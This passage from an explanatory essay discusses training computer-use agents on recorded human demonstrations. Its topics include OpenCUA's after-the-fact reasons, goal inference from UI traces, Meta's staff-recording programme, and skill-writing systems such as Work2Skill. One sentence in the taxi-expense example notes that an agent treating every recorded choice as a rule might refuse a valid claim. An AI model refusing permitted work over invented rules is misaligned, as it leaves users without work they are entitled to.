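The largest OpenCUA model, with 72 billion parameters, completed 45.0% of tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the OSWorld benchmark, when allowed 100 steps. That was the best result among open models in 2025, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.4%. The OpenCUA model had also learned from 8,000 runs that another AI agent produced, so its score doesn't measure the effect of human demonstrations alone.

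*Qwen-CUA*, which also used reasons written afterwards, has since reached 86.2%, but its developers added training with rewards and much else. Its score therefore shows that an agent trained on such reasons can be strong, but not how much the reasons contribute.

OpenCUA's results also show why accuracy on recorded steps is a weak guide to performance on live tasks. On held-out recordings from the same project, the 7-billion-parameter OpenCUA model chose an accepted action 75.2% of the time, compared with 73.1% for OpenAI's computer-use agent. On live tasks with up to 100 steps, the OpenCUA model succeeded 26.6% of the time and OpenAI's agent 31.4%. Wang and colleagues attribute their models' advantage on the recordings to training on similar tasks with the same set of actions. OpenAI's agent recognised when a recorded task was complete 80.0% of the time, compared with 44.3% for the OpenCUA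 model.

### Recovering actions from online videos

Recording people's computers is expensive, and the internet already has a huge number of software tutorials. Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Watch and Learn*, converted 53,125 YouTube videos covering 69 applications into demonstrations. The videos contain no log of clicks or keystrokes, so a model has to infer each action from the screens before and after it. Researchers call this an inverse dynamics model:

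action = g(screen before, screen after)

It learned from more than 600,000 transitions that a program recorded while operating websites automatically. The program also recorded which action it took in each transition, so nobody had to label them.

On a test set from the same source, the model identified the action and its details correctly 91.7% of the time. If errors were independent, only about one in five 19-action demonstrations would be free of mistakes at that rate. The test used automated web browsing, so the rate for real tutorials could be higher or lower.

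This approach loses more context than OpenCUA's recorder does. The model labels each action as clicking, releasing the mouse button, scrolling, typing, waiting or moving. It has no label for keyboard shortcuts, and some shortcuts leave no trace on the screen. In the "Travelers" task, OpenCUA recorded the annotator pressing Ctrl+C. A video would show a selected word and then a different window, but not that the word was on the clipboard.

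The method also discards reasons given in the tutorials. Presenters often say why they choose a setting, but the model receives only images, and a filter removes segments where the presenter talks to the camera. Some of the hidden context in these demonstrations was therefore in the original video but was lost in processing.

Even so, training on the demonstrations' screens and actions, without written reasons, raised the OSWorld-Verified score of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an existing computer-use agent, from 27.3% to 31.1%. When another method labelled the same videos less accurately, training on them lowered the score to 23.8%, which shows that incorrect actions in the data can do harm.

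Song and colleagues also tested written reasons more directly. They gave three general-purpose models relevant demonstrations to read before each task, without further training, and varied what the demonstrations contained. Gemini 2.5 Flash had written the reasons afterwards.

| Demonstrations supplied | Gemini 2.5 Flash | OpenAI o3 | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | 21.8% | 43.9% |
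| Screens | 18.4% | 21.8% | 43.9% |
| Screens and actions | 20.1% | 23.0% | 44.4% |
| Screens, actions and written reasons | 22.0% | 24.3% | 45.5% |

Adding reasons improved all three models' scores by between 1.1 and 1.9 points, a small but consistent gain of about four to seven tasks in a benchmark of some 360. This shows that the reasons were useful, but they could have helped without matching what the presenters were thinking. In most tutorials, the goal is in the title and the evidence is on the screen, so a competent guess will often be right.

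Wu and colleagues also found gains from training on their written explanations. When they added this stage before ordinary training on recorded actions, an 8-billion-parameter model completed 25.4% of the tasks in AndroidControl, a set of recorded phone tasks, up from 23.5%.

### Training on answers without a basis

Research on factual questions suggests one way unsupported reasons could do harm. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked a language model each question many times to see which answers it already knew, then trained copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including ones it had previously answered correctly. Stopping the training early avoided most of this damage.

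The answers in that experiment were true, but the model had no basis for them. Similarly, the clerk's "hold" was the right decision, but nothing on the screen supports it. A reason written afterwards adds a second unsupported statement, and this one may be false. An agent trained on many such examples might learn to state a reason whether or not it has one. This is only an analogy, because the experiment tested recall of facts missing from the model's memory, while the agent is missing information from its input.

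*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) suggests a remedy. It found that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers given for unfamiliar examples in its training data. If those answers are "I don't know", the model tends to answer that way too. For the clerk's invoice, the written thought could be "The screen doesn't show whether this supplier is in dispute, so I need to check." The recorded click would also have to change, because holding the invoice immediately doesn't follow from that thought.

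A developer would first have to find the steps that need this treatment. One option is to adapt Gekhman and colleagues' test. The developer could have a model predict the action at each step many times, without seeing the recorded action, and flag the steps where it rarely predicts what the person did. This would flag many of the clerk's holds, but also steps where the model doesn't know the software. A person would have to separate the two.

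Scoring can work against such a remedy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that common tests encourage guessing because they give no credit for admitting uncertainty. Tests on recorded steps also encourage guessing, as in the example of the clerk's invoices.

### Measuring how often the reasons are wrong

The results above measure how often agents succeed, not how often a written reason differs from the real one, so the size of the problem in existing screen data is unknown. It could be small in OpenCUA's recordings, where people mostly carried out self-contained tasks, and much larger in recordings of real office work.

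A program could catch many invented reasons using only the existing recordings. OpenCUA's reflector examines each step separately, but a stated reason often implies a rule that should hold across many steps. If the clerk held invoices because they were over $10,000, she would have held all 200 invoices above that amount, but she approved 120 of them. The program could collect every thought that cites the amount and test whether her other decisions fit. A false reason would still pass if it happened to fit every recorded case.

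Another comparison could use the data from *Learning with Challenges*, where the exploring model has to state a reason each time it acts, and a separate step later writes a new thought from the screens and the action. Comparing the two texts would show how often they differ. This would only roughly estimate how often the later thought misses the model's actual reason, because the reason it stated may not be what produced the action.

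Recordings with planted reasons would give a firmer answer. An experimenter could phone some clerks with a list of disputed suppliers, record them processing the invoices, and run the recordings through the usual process. The experimenter would know the true reason for every hold, and could count how many of the written thoughts attribute the hold to the amount, how many cite an approval limit that doesn't exist, and how many state that the screen gives no reason. The experimenter could then train one agent on the clicks with those thoughts and another on the clicks alone, to test whether the invented reasons change what an agent does once the disputes are over.

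## Guessing the goal of a recording that states no task

OpenCUA's annotators wrote down their goal for each recording. When a company records employees during their ordinary work, usually nobody writes down the goal, so a developer first has to infer it from the clicks. Meta began collecting recordings of this kind in April 2026.

### Meta's recordings of its own staff

Meta installed software called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) on its US employees' work computers. According to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), it captured mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and took occasional snapshots of the screen. A memo to staff said the software was meant to improve Meta's models where they struggle to use computers as people do, for example with dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts,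 and that employees could help "simply by doing their daily work". A company spokesperson said Meta would use the data only to train models, not to assess employees' performance.

In May, the Reuters reporters Paul and Sterling found that the list of monitored apps and websites had more than 200 entries. Meta also told staff that the tool would capture emails and direct messages that people outside the US sent to their American colleagues. One employee analysed the tool's log files and reported that the tool also collected web addresses, code changes and anything people copied and pasted. Meta called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to answer questions about them.

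At first, no employee could opt out of Meta's recording programme. More than 1,500 employees had signed a petition against it by the time Meta made concessions in June, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*. The concessions let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for exemptions (Paul, 2026, *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns*).

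Three weeks later Meta halted the programme because an employee had reported that everyone in the company could open the collected data. Reuters' *Meta to pause internal mouse-tracking tech while examining data security issues* (2026) lists private conversations and "people & performance data" among the exposed material. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data.

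The programme was still suspended in mid-September, when Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that the petition had more than 1,800 signatures. Meta had not cancelled the programme, and indicated that participation would be optional if it returned.

It is not publicly known whether any model was trained on the recordings. Paul and Rozen of Reuters reported that Meta's chief technology officer told staff in July that a review of the incident indicated that no employee data had gone into AI training. But in September, Business Standard wrote that Meta had not explained how it used the data or whether it trained models on it. MCI is therefore an example of what companies want to record, and it provides no evidence about what an agent would learn from the recordings.

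### The missing task

Press accounts of MCI mention no step in which employees state what they are doing. This may hardly matter for the purpose stated in the memo. A recording of someone opening a dropdown menu and picking "Germany" shows how the menu works, regardless of why the person chose it.

Meta's broader aim, however, was to build agents that carry out work tasks on their own. The employee who analysed the logs contrasted an AI that clicks a dropdown for you with one "that knows which dropdown to click". To know which one to click, an agent has to connect clicks with goals.

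If training leaves out the goal, the goal becomes one more piece of hidden context, and behavioural cloning averages over it:

P(a | s) = Σ_g P(g | s) × P(a | s, g)

Here a is the action, s is the recorded situation and g ranges over the goals the person might have had. Suppose 70% of the employees who open a travel form want to confirm a trip and 30% want to cancel one. A policy trained only on their screens and clicks will press "cancel" 30% of the time. It can't learn to follow a request to confirm, because no request appears in its training data. A developer can fix this by attaching a written goal to each recording, but for thousands of hours of recorded office work, a model would probably have to write most of the goals.

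### What a pause removes

Another gap comes from employees choosing when to pause recording. Engadget's *Meta will reportedly let employees take 30-minute breaks from its tracking program* quotes Meta's memo, which offers the pause to employees who need to "check something personal". If they pause to look at their own tax forms, the recording loses little that an office agent needs. But Business Standard says the pause is for sensitive tasks, and some of those are part of the job. A manager might pause before answering a complaint, or a clerk before reading a supplier's angry email.

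The effect depends on why people pause. By Bayes' rule, the frequencies in the recordings are

P(a | s, recorded) = P(a | s) × P(recorded | a, s) / P(recorded | s)

If the chance of recording depends only on what is on the screen, the last two terms are equal and cancel. The recordings then contain fewer examples of some screens, but the frequency of each action on a given screen is still correct. If the chance also depends on the action, or on a hidden reason for it, those frequencies are wrong.

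Suppose the clerk pauses the recorder for three out of every four disputed invoices, because she has the supplier's correspondence open, and never pauses it for any other invoice. The recording then omits 60 of her 200 large invoices, and she held all 60. It shows her holding 20 of the remaining 140, or 14%, when she held 40% of the 200. Across invoices of every size, it shows her holding 2.7% when she held 10%.

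An agent that learned these figures would be too confident that large invoices are safe. If its developer had told it to ask the clerk whenever the chance of a hold exceeded 20%, it would have asked about large invoices before the pauses but about none of them afterwards. Tennenholtz and colleagues showed how badly an imitator can do when the mix of hidden factors changes between recording and use, and selective pauses create such a change even if the office stays the same.

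Exemptions remove whole jobs from the recordings. heise online's *After protests* reports that employees could apply for one if they handled sensitive content, had limited bandwidth at home or had limited access to power in the field. A developer can easily see that there are no recordings from the legal team, but gaps in the clerk's file are harder to notice because the file looks complete.

The pauses probably had little effect on Meta's own data, since employees could pause recording for only about three weeks, but Meta has published no figures on when they did so. An opt-in version would raise the problem again, because people who volunteer may do different work from those who don't. Employees also have good reasons to keep some things private, so forcing them to record everything is a poor solution. A recorder could log when each pause began and ended and which application was open.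 This wouldn't recover the missing actions, but it would show the developer which frequencies not to trust.

### Google's test for recovering a goal

In *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories*, Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues (2025) studied how well people and models can infer a user's unstated goal. In their task, the reverse of ordinary computer use, a model receives the user's actions with a screenshot at each step and writes a sentence describing the goal. They assume that the user achieved it.

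To mark the answers, they needed a way to decide whether two sentences describe the same goal. Let F(A) be the set of all reasonable traces that would achieve goal A. Then

A satisfies B if F(A) ⊆ F(B)

which means that anyone who achieves A has also achieved B. Buying the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh satisfies the goal of buying a train ticket to Edinburgh, but not the other way round. Two descriptions match if each satisfies the other, and match partially if only one does.

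This test covers what would happen on another day. Suppose the cheapest flight to London costs $450, and someone books it. "Buy the cheapest flight" and "book a flight for under $500" both fit the recording, but meeting one goal does not guarantee meeting the other. If every fare rose above $500, a person with the first goal would still book, while a person with the second would not. An agent that infers the wrong goal will behave correctly until prices change.

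Berkovitch and colleagues took their traces from two datasets that other researchers built for training agents. In Mind2Web, annotators proposed tasks for popular websites and then recorded themselves doing them. Android in the Zoo is a filtered collection of phone tasks. Berkovitch and colleagues treated each trace's original task as the correct answer. Two people who did not know the datasets each described the goals of 50 traces from each dataset, and Berkovitch's team also graded 100 answers per dataset from each of two models.

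| Who described the goal | Web: match | Web: partial match | Phone: match | Phone: partial match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 13% | 76% | 22% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58% | 22% | 57% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 44% | 42% | 59% | 19% |

The models are from 2024, and newer ones would probably score higher. Better eyesight or reasoning wouldn't completely remove the limit on the human scores, though. On the phone tasks, the two people's descriptions matched each other 94% of the time but matched the real task only 76% of the time. In most of the cases where they didn't match the real task, the phone was already in the state the task required. Someone told to turn on the WiFi opened the settings, saw that it was already on and stopped. Both observers would reasonably conclude that the person wanted to see the WiFi settings. A developer who checks inferred goals by asking a second observer would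 therefore overestimate how many are right.

Automatic marking adds another source of error. Three of the researchers agreed closely when they judged the same answers, with Cohen's kappa between 0.77 and 0.91, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When GPT-4o was the judge, its kappa against the human marks was only 0.48.

### Why one trace fits several goals

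One person in the web dataset had to book a truck with 12-inch wheels. Only one truck on the list had them, and it was also the cheapest. Both observers wrote that the person wanted the cheapest truck.

Their mistake was a sensible guess. The probability of a goal given a trace is

P(g | trace) ∝ P(g) × P(trace | g)

If both goals lead to the same clicks, the second factor is the same for both, and only P(g), how common each goal is to begin with, can distinguish them. If nine customers want the cheapest truck for every one who wants 12-inch wheels, the observer should be 90% sure of the wrong goal in this case. An agent that learned that goal would book an unsuitable truck as soon as one was cheaper.

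Clicks are more informative when the software makes people specify what they want. In another trace, someone looking for things to do in London selected filters for "up to 1 hour" and four stars, and both requirements were in the assigned task. Sorting a list by price similarly suggests that price matters to the person. The truck customer did nothing like this, so the observers guessed the most common goal.

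Typed words are often the best evidence of a user's goal. People had little difficulty with the group of phone tasks that consisted mainly of search queries, because users typed what they wanted. They found shopping tasks harder, and often couldn't tell that someone had chosen an item because it was the cheapest or the first result. But recording typed words conflicts with privacy. According to heise online, the protections in Meta's June memo include summarising activities instead of recording the exact words people type, which could remove the clearest clue to their goals.

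Models also tend to mistake the result of a search for its purpose. When the task was to read recent news about Apple stock, a model might answer that the user wanted to read one particular article, because the recording showed the user opening it. The user probably didn't know that the article existed. Berkovitch and colleagues found this error in both models. It would be harmful in training data, because an agent would learn to look for last week's article instead of today's news.

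Berkovitch and colleagues conclude that most of the web traces are probably unambiguous. The original task and both human descriptions all matched in 72% of them, and two of the three matched in another 24%. A description such as "book a table at this sushi restaurant" may also be good enough for many purposes, even if the person would have been happy with any restaurant nearby.

### Describing each step before guessing the goal

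A later Google project tried to infer goals from recordings using models small enough to run on a phone or in a browser, so that the recordings would not have to leave the user's device. The exposure at Meta shows the appeal of keeping them there. *Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) found that small models struggled to keep track of a whole recording at once, so it split the work into two stages.

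In the first stage, a model summarises one step at a time. It receives the screenshot, the action, and the steps immediately before and after, then lists the important details on the screen and what the user did. Models kept adding theories about what the user wanted, so the researchers gave them a separate field for speculation, which a program deletes. OpenCUA's process instead requires an explanation of every click and keeps it.

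In the second stage, another model reads all the summaries and writes the goal. Cohen and colleagues trained this model with the summaries as the input and the original task as the target. At first it invented details. They traced this to training examples in which the summaries left out details from the task, which taught the model to add facts that weren't in its input.

For example, suppose the task was "book a flight to Boston on Friday with a vegetarian meal", and the summaries mention Boston and Friday but no meal. To reproduce the target, the model has to guess the meal. After training on many such examples, it will add meals, dates or seat preferences to other people's bookings. Cohen and colleagues therefore had a large language model remove from each target whatever the summaries did not support. Here the target would become "book a flight to Boston on Friday", which the model can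 get right by reading the summaries.

They scored the results by splitting each description into separate facts. Precision is the share of the predicted facts that belong to the true goal, recall is the share of the true facts that the prediction includes, and F1 combines the two.

| Model and method | F1, web tasks | F1, phone tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, reasoning step by step | 0.659 | 0.594 |
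| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, trained on whole traces | 0.653 | 0.611 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, two stages | 0.752 | 0.630 |
| Qwen2 VL 7B, reasoning step by step | 0.563 | 0.538 |
| Qwen2 VL 7B, trained on whole traces | 0.610 | 0.506 |
| Qwen2 VL 7B, two stages | 0.623 | 0.608 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, reasoning step by step | 0.730 | 0.634 |

The two-stage method had the best F1 for both small models on both datasets. The small Gemini model using this method roughly equalled Gemini 1.5 Pro, which cost more than 30 times as much per token. Small differences in the table mean little, because the score varied with a standard deviation of 0.016 across repeated measurements.

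Removing unsupported details from the targets raised precision on the web tasks from 0.756 to 0.814 but lowered recall from 0.773 to 0.746. F1 rose by 0.014, which is within the noise, so the main effect was fewer false details and more missing ones. This is probably better for training an agent, because a user can add a missing detail to a request, while a false detail in the training data teaches the agent to do things nobody asked for.

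Cohen and colleagues also followed individual facts through the two stages. The summaries lost 16% of the facts in the true goals, and the second stage dropped 18% of those that were left. About 8% of the facts in the final descriptions appeared in no summary, and 20% of the rest were not part of the true goal. When the researchers read 20 answers themselves, they found eight cases of omission in the second stage, six of misread screens, six of details missing from the summaries and four of invented information.

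The 20% figure shows a limit of the cleaning step. The step removes details that are missing from the summaries, but it can't identify details that were on the screen but irrelevant to the person's choice. It would keep the truck's low price, for example, or the amount on one of the clerk's invoices.

### Assigned tasks and real work

In both studies, the person had a written task before the recording began. That lets researchers mark the answers, but it also makes the problem easier than with recordings like Meta's.

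An assigned task is short and has clear limits. The web traces average 7.3 steps and each stays on one site, while the traces in AndroidControl, Cohen and colleagues' phone dataset, average 5.5 steps. A recording of a working day isn't divided into tasks, and people switch between them. There are more than half a million ways to divide 20 actions between two tasks. Most are implausible, but a model still has to decide whether a glance at the calendar belonged to an invoice, a travel booking or neither. Both groups of researchers say their datasets lack changing goals, and Berkovitch and colleagues also mention interruptions by other tasks.

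Real workers also fail or give up. Someone who wants to book a flight but closes the page after seeing the price leaves a trace that fits "find out what the flight costs". In their manual evaluation, Berkovitch and colleagues excluded traces that did not achieve the assigned task. These and other unusable examples made up 17% of the phone traces they checked and about 5% of the web traces. Excluding them was reasonable for testing models, but a company can't exclude failed traces from its own recordings unless it already knows what each employee was trying to do.

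Cohen and colleagues met the same difficulty in AndroidControl, whose creators had not checked each trace against its task. They give the example of a person told to delete all emails from a certain sender when there were none, so no observer could tell from the recording that the goal was to delete anything. The researchers had experts write new goal descriptions for 100 of these traces, and the two-stage method's F1 rose from 0.596 against the original tasks to 0.701 against the experts' descriptions.

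They take this as evidence that the original labels were noisy. But the experts, like the model, worked from the trace, so the higher score partly measures agreement between two observers. The WiFi example suggests that observers can agree and still be wrong about the person's goal. The experts' versions are better targets for describing what happened on the screen, but the original tasks still contain information about what the person wanted that the experts could not recover.

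An assigned task also contains all the reasons the person needs. The truck customer wanted 12-inch wheels only because the instructions specified them. At work, the instruction is often the least informative part of a task. A model would easily infer that the clerk was processing the day's invoices, and that answer would count as correct on a benchmark, but an agent couldn't learn from it which invoices to hold.

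A more specific guess might be better or worse. "Hold every invoice above $10,000" does not fit the trace, because the clerk approved 120 of those. "Hold everything from these suppliers" fits perfectly, but only stays right until a dispute ends or a new one begins. The most useful description would be that she held every invoice from certain suppliers for a reason the screen does not show. Neither study's scoring would reward a model for adding that the reason is not shown. Cohen and colleagues' cleaned targets train a model to leave out a reason it can't see, but not to point out that one is missing.

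## Turning one recorded demonstration into reusable instructions

A person who records a task on purpose can state the goal beforehand and check afterwards how the agent interpreted the recording. Several products and research systems now work this way. A model turns a single recording into a skill, a set of reusable instructions that an agent reads when it performs the task. The agent doesn't need retraining, and the demonstrator can edit the skill.

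### Recording a skill in Codex and Claude

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026), Record & Replay launched on June 18, 2026, as a feature of the company's Codex app for Macs. In the process described in OpenAI's *Record & Replay*, the user tells Codex the goal and any inputs that might vary, approves the recording and performs the task. Codex observes her actions and the contents of her windows until she stops the recording. It then drafts a skill that lists the steps, the information they require, when to use the workflow and how to check the result. Later she can ask Codex to use the skill with new values, such as a different file or date range. Codex can also use plugins or browser actions instead of repeating her clicks.

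The announcement, *Introducing Record & Replay*, describes the result as an "inspectable, editable skill". Editing matters because the recording leaves things out. OpenAI advises users to refine the skill "to call out hidden preferences that matter", such as naming conventions, field defaults and decision points. Users therefore have to work out which of their preferences the recording didn't show.

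Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* describes "Record a skill", a similar feature in Claude for Mac that captures the screen, clicks, typing and voice for up to about ten minutes. Claude then proposes a new skill or a change to an existing one, and the user can read the full text before saving it.

Anthropic suggests that people talk as they work, because narration can explain "why you skip a step or how you choose between two options". The clerk could say that a supplier had phoned about an invoice, and Claude could put that in the skill. But people don't always give reasons, and one user replying to OpenAI's announcement remarked that the audio is often just a list of where the speaker is clicking. Anthropic keeps only screenshots once Claude has reviewed the recording, so a spoken reason is lost unless Claude writes it down.

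Neither company's documentation reports how often the skills capture what the user intended. The available measurements come from research systems.

### How Work2Skill reads a recording

*Work2Skill* describes a recorder and an agent that writes skills from its recordings. The recorder puts screen video, still images, mouse and keyboard activity, and the names of on-screen elements on one timeline. In one recording, the log shows a click on a button named "Calendar" 3.9 seconds after the start. The writing agent can look up the image from that moment and then a later video frame to see what the click did. The match between a click and an element name is sometimes an estimate, because if the recorder can't identify what the person clicked, it may take the name from an interface event up to three seconds away.

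The agent reads the task text, then decides which parts of the recording to inspect. It starts writing before it has seen everything and goes back to the recording to answer questions that come up as it writes. In one published case, it looked at 22 images, sampled a 156-second video twice and revised its draft.

A written policy governs what goes into the skill. The agent must leave out screen coordinates and timestamps, and replace names, dates and amounts specific to the demonstration with inputs from the new task. It must keep anything that determines the right result, such as formulas, thresholds, quantities, the order of steps and the rules for choosing between items. The policy also forbids turning a single observed value or incidental action into a general requirement. A demonstration of changing stored data shows the agent how to make such a change, but doesn't authorise the agent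 to make it on other occasions.

When the recording doesn't settle a question, the skill has to include either a check the agent can make on the screen or a stated limitation. The agent must not invent a hidden condition for success. When a writer adds reasons after the fact, as in OpenCUA's training data, neither option is available because the writer has to explain every click.

In one published skill, the task was to book a restaurant for ten people next Friday, find three alternatives, mark the best two as favourites and then confirm the booking. The request gave no time for dinner. Under the skill, the agent keeps the default time in the booking form and, if that time isn't available, doesn't confirm another one without permission. The agent can check availability on the screen, and keeping the default is sensible, but one recording can't show whether the demonstrator wanted that time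 or never looked at the field.

The policy depends on the writing agent noticing that something is uncertain. Like OpenCUA's generator, the agent might wrongly assume that the clerk acted because of the $12,400 amount on the invoice. A final program checks that the agent has read the task and reread its finished skill, but not that the skill is correct.

### Gains on original and changed tasks

*Work2Skill* tests the method with 350 successful demonstrations, about eight and a half hours in total. Of these, 286 cover tasks from OSWorld-Verified and 64 come from *MyPCBench* (2026), whose tasks run on a computer filled with one person's bank transactions, emails, calendar events and bookings. The agent may need a fact that isn't in the request, such as which restaurant the person orders from every Friday. It can find that fact on the computer, but it couldn't find what someone said in a phone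 call there.

On those 64 tasks, skills raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which includes partial credit, from 74.73 to 85.27 out of 100. The number of tasks that earned full credit rose from 15 (23.44%) to 31 (48.44%).

The experimenters then changed the requirements of all 64 tasks and reused the old skills. For example, a task to book a Friday evening flight to New York with a seat on the left became one to book a Tuesday morning flight to Philadelphia with a seat on the right. Average scores rose by 3.93 to 8.64 points, depending on the model. This suggests that the skills generally didn't include the original details as rules, which would have done harm on the new tasks.

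| Model | Original tasks, no skill | Original tasks, with skill | Changed tasks, no skill | Changed tasks, with skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.73 | 85.27 | 73.45 | 81.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.53 | 86.20 | 83.30 | 87.23 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.38 | 44.56 | 42.94 | 51.58 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.27 | 34.11 | 27.80 | 36.25 |

These gains depended on what the writing agent could see. The experimenters withheld one kind of evidence at a time: the images linked to actions, the names of on-screen elements, or the input log together with the markings it adds to images. With each removal, GPT-5.5's score on the original tasks fell by 5.02 to 10.63 points, and it earned full credit on 9 to 14 fewer tasks. The score fell most without the images, to about 74.6, which is no better than its score without a skill, even though the writing agent could still sample the video.

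The gains also depended on whether the model that wrote the skills picked out what mattered in the recording. GPT-5.5 scored 75.81 when it followed skills that the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B had written from the same demonstrations, only about one point more than it scored without a skill.

### Separating the rule while the agent works

Work2Skill removes details specific to the original demonstration when it writes the skill. Two other systems leave more of this work to the agent that performs the new task.

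*ShowUI-Aloha* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps a step-by-step account of the recorded demonstration. For each step, a model describes the screen, the user's apparent intent, the action and the expected result. The account keeps details specific to that demonstration, such as which file the user copied and to which folder. A planning model later reads the account alongside a new request and the current screen, and selects the parts that apply.

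To test this, people demonstrated altered versions of the tasks the agent would face. One task was to copy every file whose name ended in "failed.ipynb" to a new location and keep the folder structure. The person demonstrated copying a single file called "pikachu" from one folder to another. The recording showed how to copy a file, but only the agent's written task specified which files to copy.

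The system completed 217 of 361 tasks (60.1%). Zhang, Guo and colleagues say this figure isn't directly comparable with the scores of agents that had no demonstrations. A better comparison comes from 30 tasks that they ran both with and without demonstrations. The agent completed 63.3% with them and 36.7% without, a difference of eight tasks.

*UI-Mate* divides a demonstration into subtasks, each with a goal, a test for completion and a list of described actions. In the formula from the first section, this adds a fourth input:

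π(reasoning, action | x, h, o, g)

Here g contains the goals of all the subtasks and the details of the current subtask. The agent moves to the next subtask when the screen passes the completion test. If the demonstration conflicts with the screen, the agent should follow the screen.

The developers trained the agent on a mix of demonstrations, some that matched the screen and others that partly conflicted with it or were unrelated to it. They also left out small steps, such as closing a pop-up window, so the agent couldn't succeed by just copying the listed steps.

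Giving the agent a demonstration of the same task raised its rate of full success on 33 office tasks from 17.2% to 35.4%, and its average score on 30 OSWorld tasks from 40.3 to 65.8. The developers had chosen those 30 because the agent had failed them without a demonstration and a stronger agent could solve them, so the gain would probably be smaller on a more typical set of tasks. The agent scored lower with a demonstration on four of the 30, and the developers suspect that it misapplied the demonstration or that the demonstration conflicted with what was on the screen.

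Related tasks were harder. In a pilot with ten tasks, human recordings of similar work helped on balance only after the developers repeated the demonstrated part once for each item in the new task. A person who watches a colleague update one of five customer records would usually understand that the other four need the same update. The pilot suggests that the agent can't yet reliably make that inference.

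*Work2Skill* compares its skills with text from ShowUI-Aloha, using the same recordings. With the skills, GPT-5.5 scored 85.27 on the original tasks and 81.75 on the changed ones, compared with 77.48 and 75.50 with the ShowUI-Aloha text. This favours removing the details in advance, but it isn't a test of the complete ShowUI-Aloha system, because the experimenters kept only its descriptions of actions and dropped what it had written about the screen, the user's intentions and the expected results.

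Following the live screen helps an agent avoid some mistakes, such as looking for a button in its old position. It doesn't help when the agent has inferred the wrong reason for an action and the right reason was never on the screen. For example, an agent that has wrongly learned to hold large invoices will still find large invoices on the screen, but nothing there to show that the rule is wrong.

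### A rule, a preference or an accident

Suppose an employee records herself claiming $48 for a taxi. The form accepts photos and PDFs, and she attaches the receipt as a PDF. She charges the ride to the sales department and leaves the comment box empty.

Each choice has at least three possible explanations. The finance department may reject photos, which would make the PDF a rule. She may prefer PDFs because they are easier to file, or the PDF may have been the first copy of the receipt she found. A manager may have told her that sales pays for visits to this client, or she may have left the form's default department unchanged. With three explanations for each of three choices, the recording fits 27 combinations.

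These differences matter if the employee has only a photo for her next claim. If a rule requires a PDF, the agent should convert the photo. If she just prefers PDFs, converting it would be considerate, but she would still get paid if the agent submitted the photo. If she used a PDF by accident, the agent can ignore the format. An agent that treats everything as a rule might also refuse to submit a valid claim.

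One can weigh these explanations in the same way as the possible goals of a trace. Suppose the three explanations for the PDF alone are equally likely at first. She would attach a PDF every time if she were following a rule, 90% of the time if she preferred PDFs, and half the time if the choice were accidental. After one recording, the probabilities are 42% for a rule, 38% for a preference and 21% for an accident. One demonstration changes them only a little from the initial 33% each.

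After five claims with PDFs, the chance of an accident falls to 2%, but the chance of a preference is still 36%. It would take 22 such claims to make a rule ten times as likely as a preference. If she never departed from her preference, no number of her own recordings would distinguish it from a rule.

Recordings from colleagues could help, since a photo that finance accepted would show that PDFs aren't compulsory. But finance may not decide on a claim until weeks after the recording ends. It would be quicker to ask her, or to look up the expenses policy if the company has one.

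Work2Skill's writing policy would allow a cautious instruction: "Check whether the form requires a PDF. The recording does not show why the user chose one." This is better than an invented rule, although checking the form helps only if the form states the requirement. For the charge to the sales department, the skill may be able to include only a limitation, and the agent would need some way to act on it. In the OSWorld tests, the agent could look at the screen, use the mouse and keyboard, and wait, but it had no tool for asking the user a question.

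### Everyone had the task text

The gains in these tests are little evidence of whether agents can infer hidden reasons, because the demonstrators had few of them. In *Work2Skill*, a person performed a task from a written instruction, and both the agent that wrote the skill and the agent that later performed the task received the same instruction. In the changed versions of the task, the new instruction stated every new requirement. For example, the agent was told to choose a seat on the right, so it didn't have to work out why the demonstrator had chosen the left.

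ShowUI-Aloha's demonstrators worked from different instructions, but the agent still received a full description of its own task. In *UI-Mate*'s office tests, the demonstrator was a stronger AI agent doing the same task on the same kind of screen, with no phone calls or memories of the company to draw on.

These tests mainly measure procedural knowledge, or knowing how to do something in a particular program. For example, one of UI-Mate's tasks was to choose which bullet a character fires in a video game. Without a demonstration, the agent changed one copy of the character in the current level. The demonstration showed that it should change the character's reusable template instead. The two edits look almost the same on the screen, but only the second gave the required result. A person could have learned this from a manual, and no private reason was involved.

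In the restaurant task, GPT-5.5 earned 55 points out of 100 with text from ShowUI-Aloha and 100 with the skill. The run that scored 55 didn't finish inspecting the three alternatives or saving the best two as favourites. The request asked for both, so in this case the skill helped the agent complete the stated task.

Much office work depends on procedural knowledge. But *Work2Skill* introduces its method with the incomplete request "submit my reimbursement", and its tests don't reproduce that situation. An experimenter could do so by telling only the demonstrator that finance rejects photos, then giving the agent the recording and the same short request. This would show whether the resulting skill includes the rule, omits it or lists the reason for the PDF as unknown.

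### What the demonstrator can correct

A written skill lets the demonstrator supply what the recording lacks. If the clerk's skill said "hold invoices above $10,000", she would probably see at once that this was wrong, and she could replace it with "hold invoices from suppliers in dispute, and ask me for the current list". She would find the same mistake much harder to spot in a neural network trained on her invoices, because the rule isn't written out anywhere in the network.

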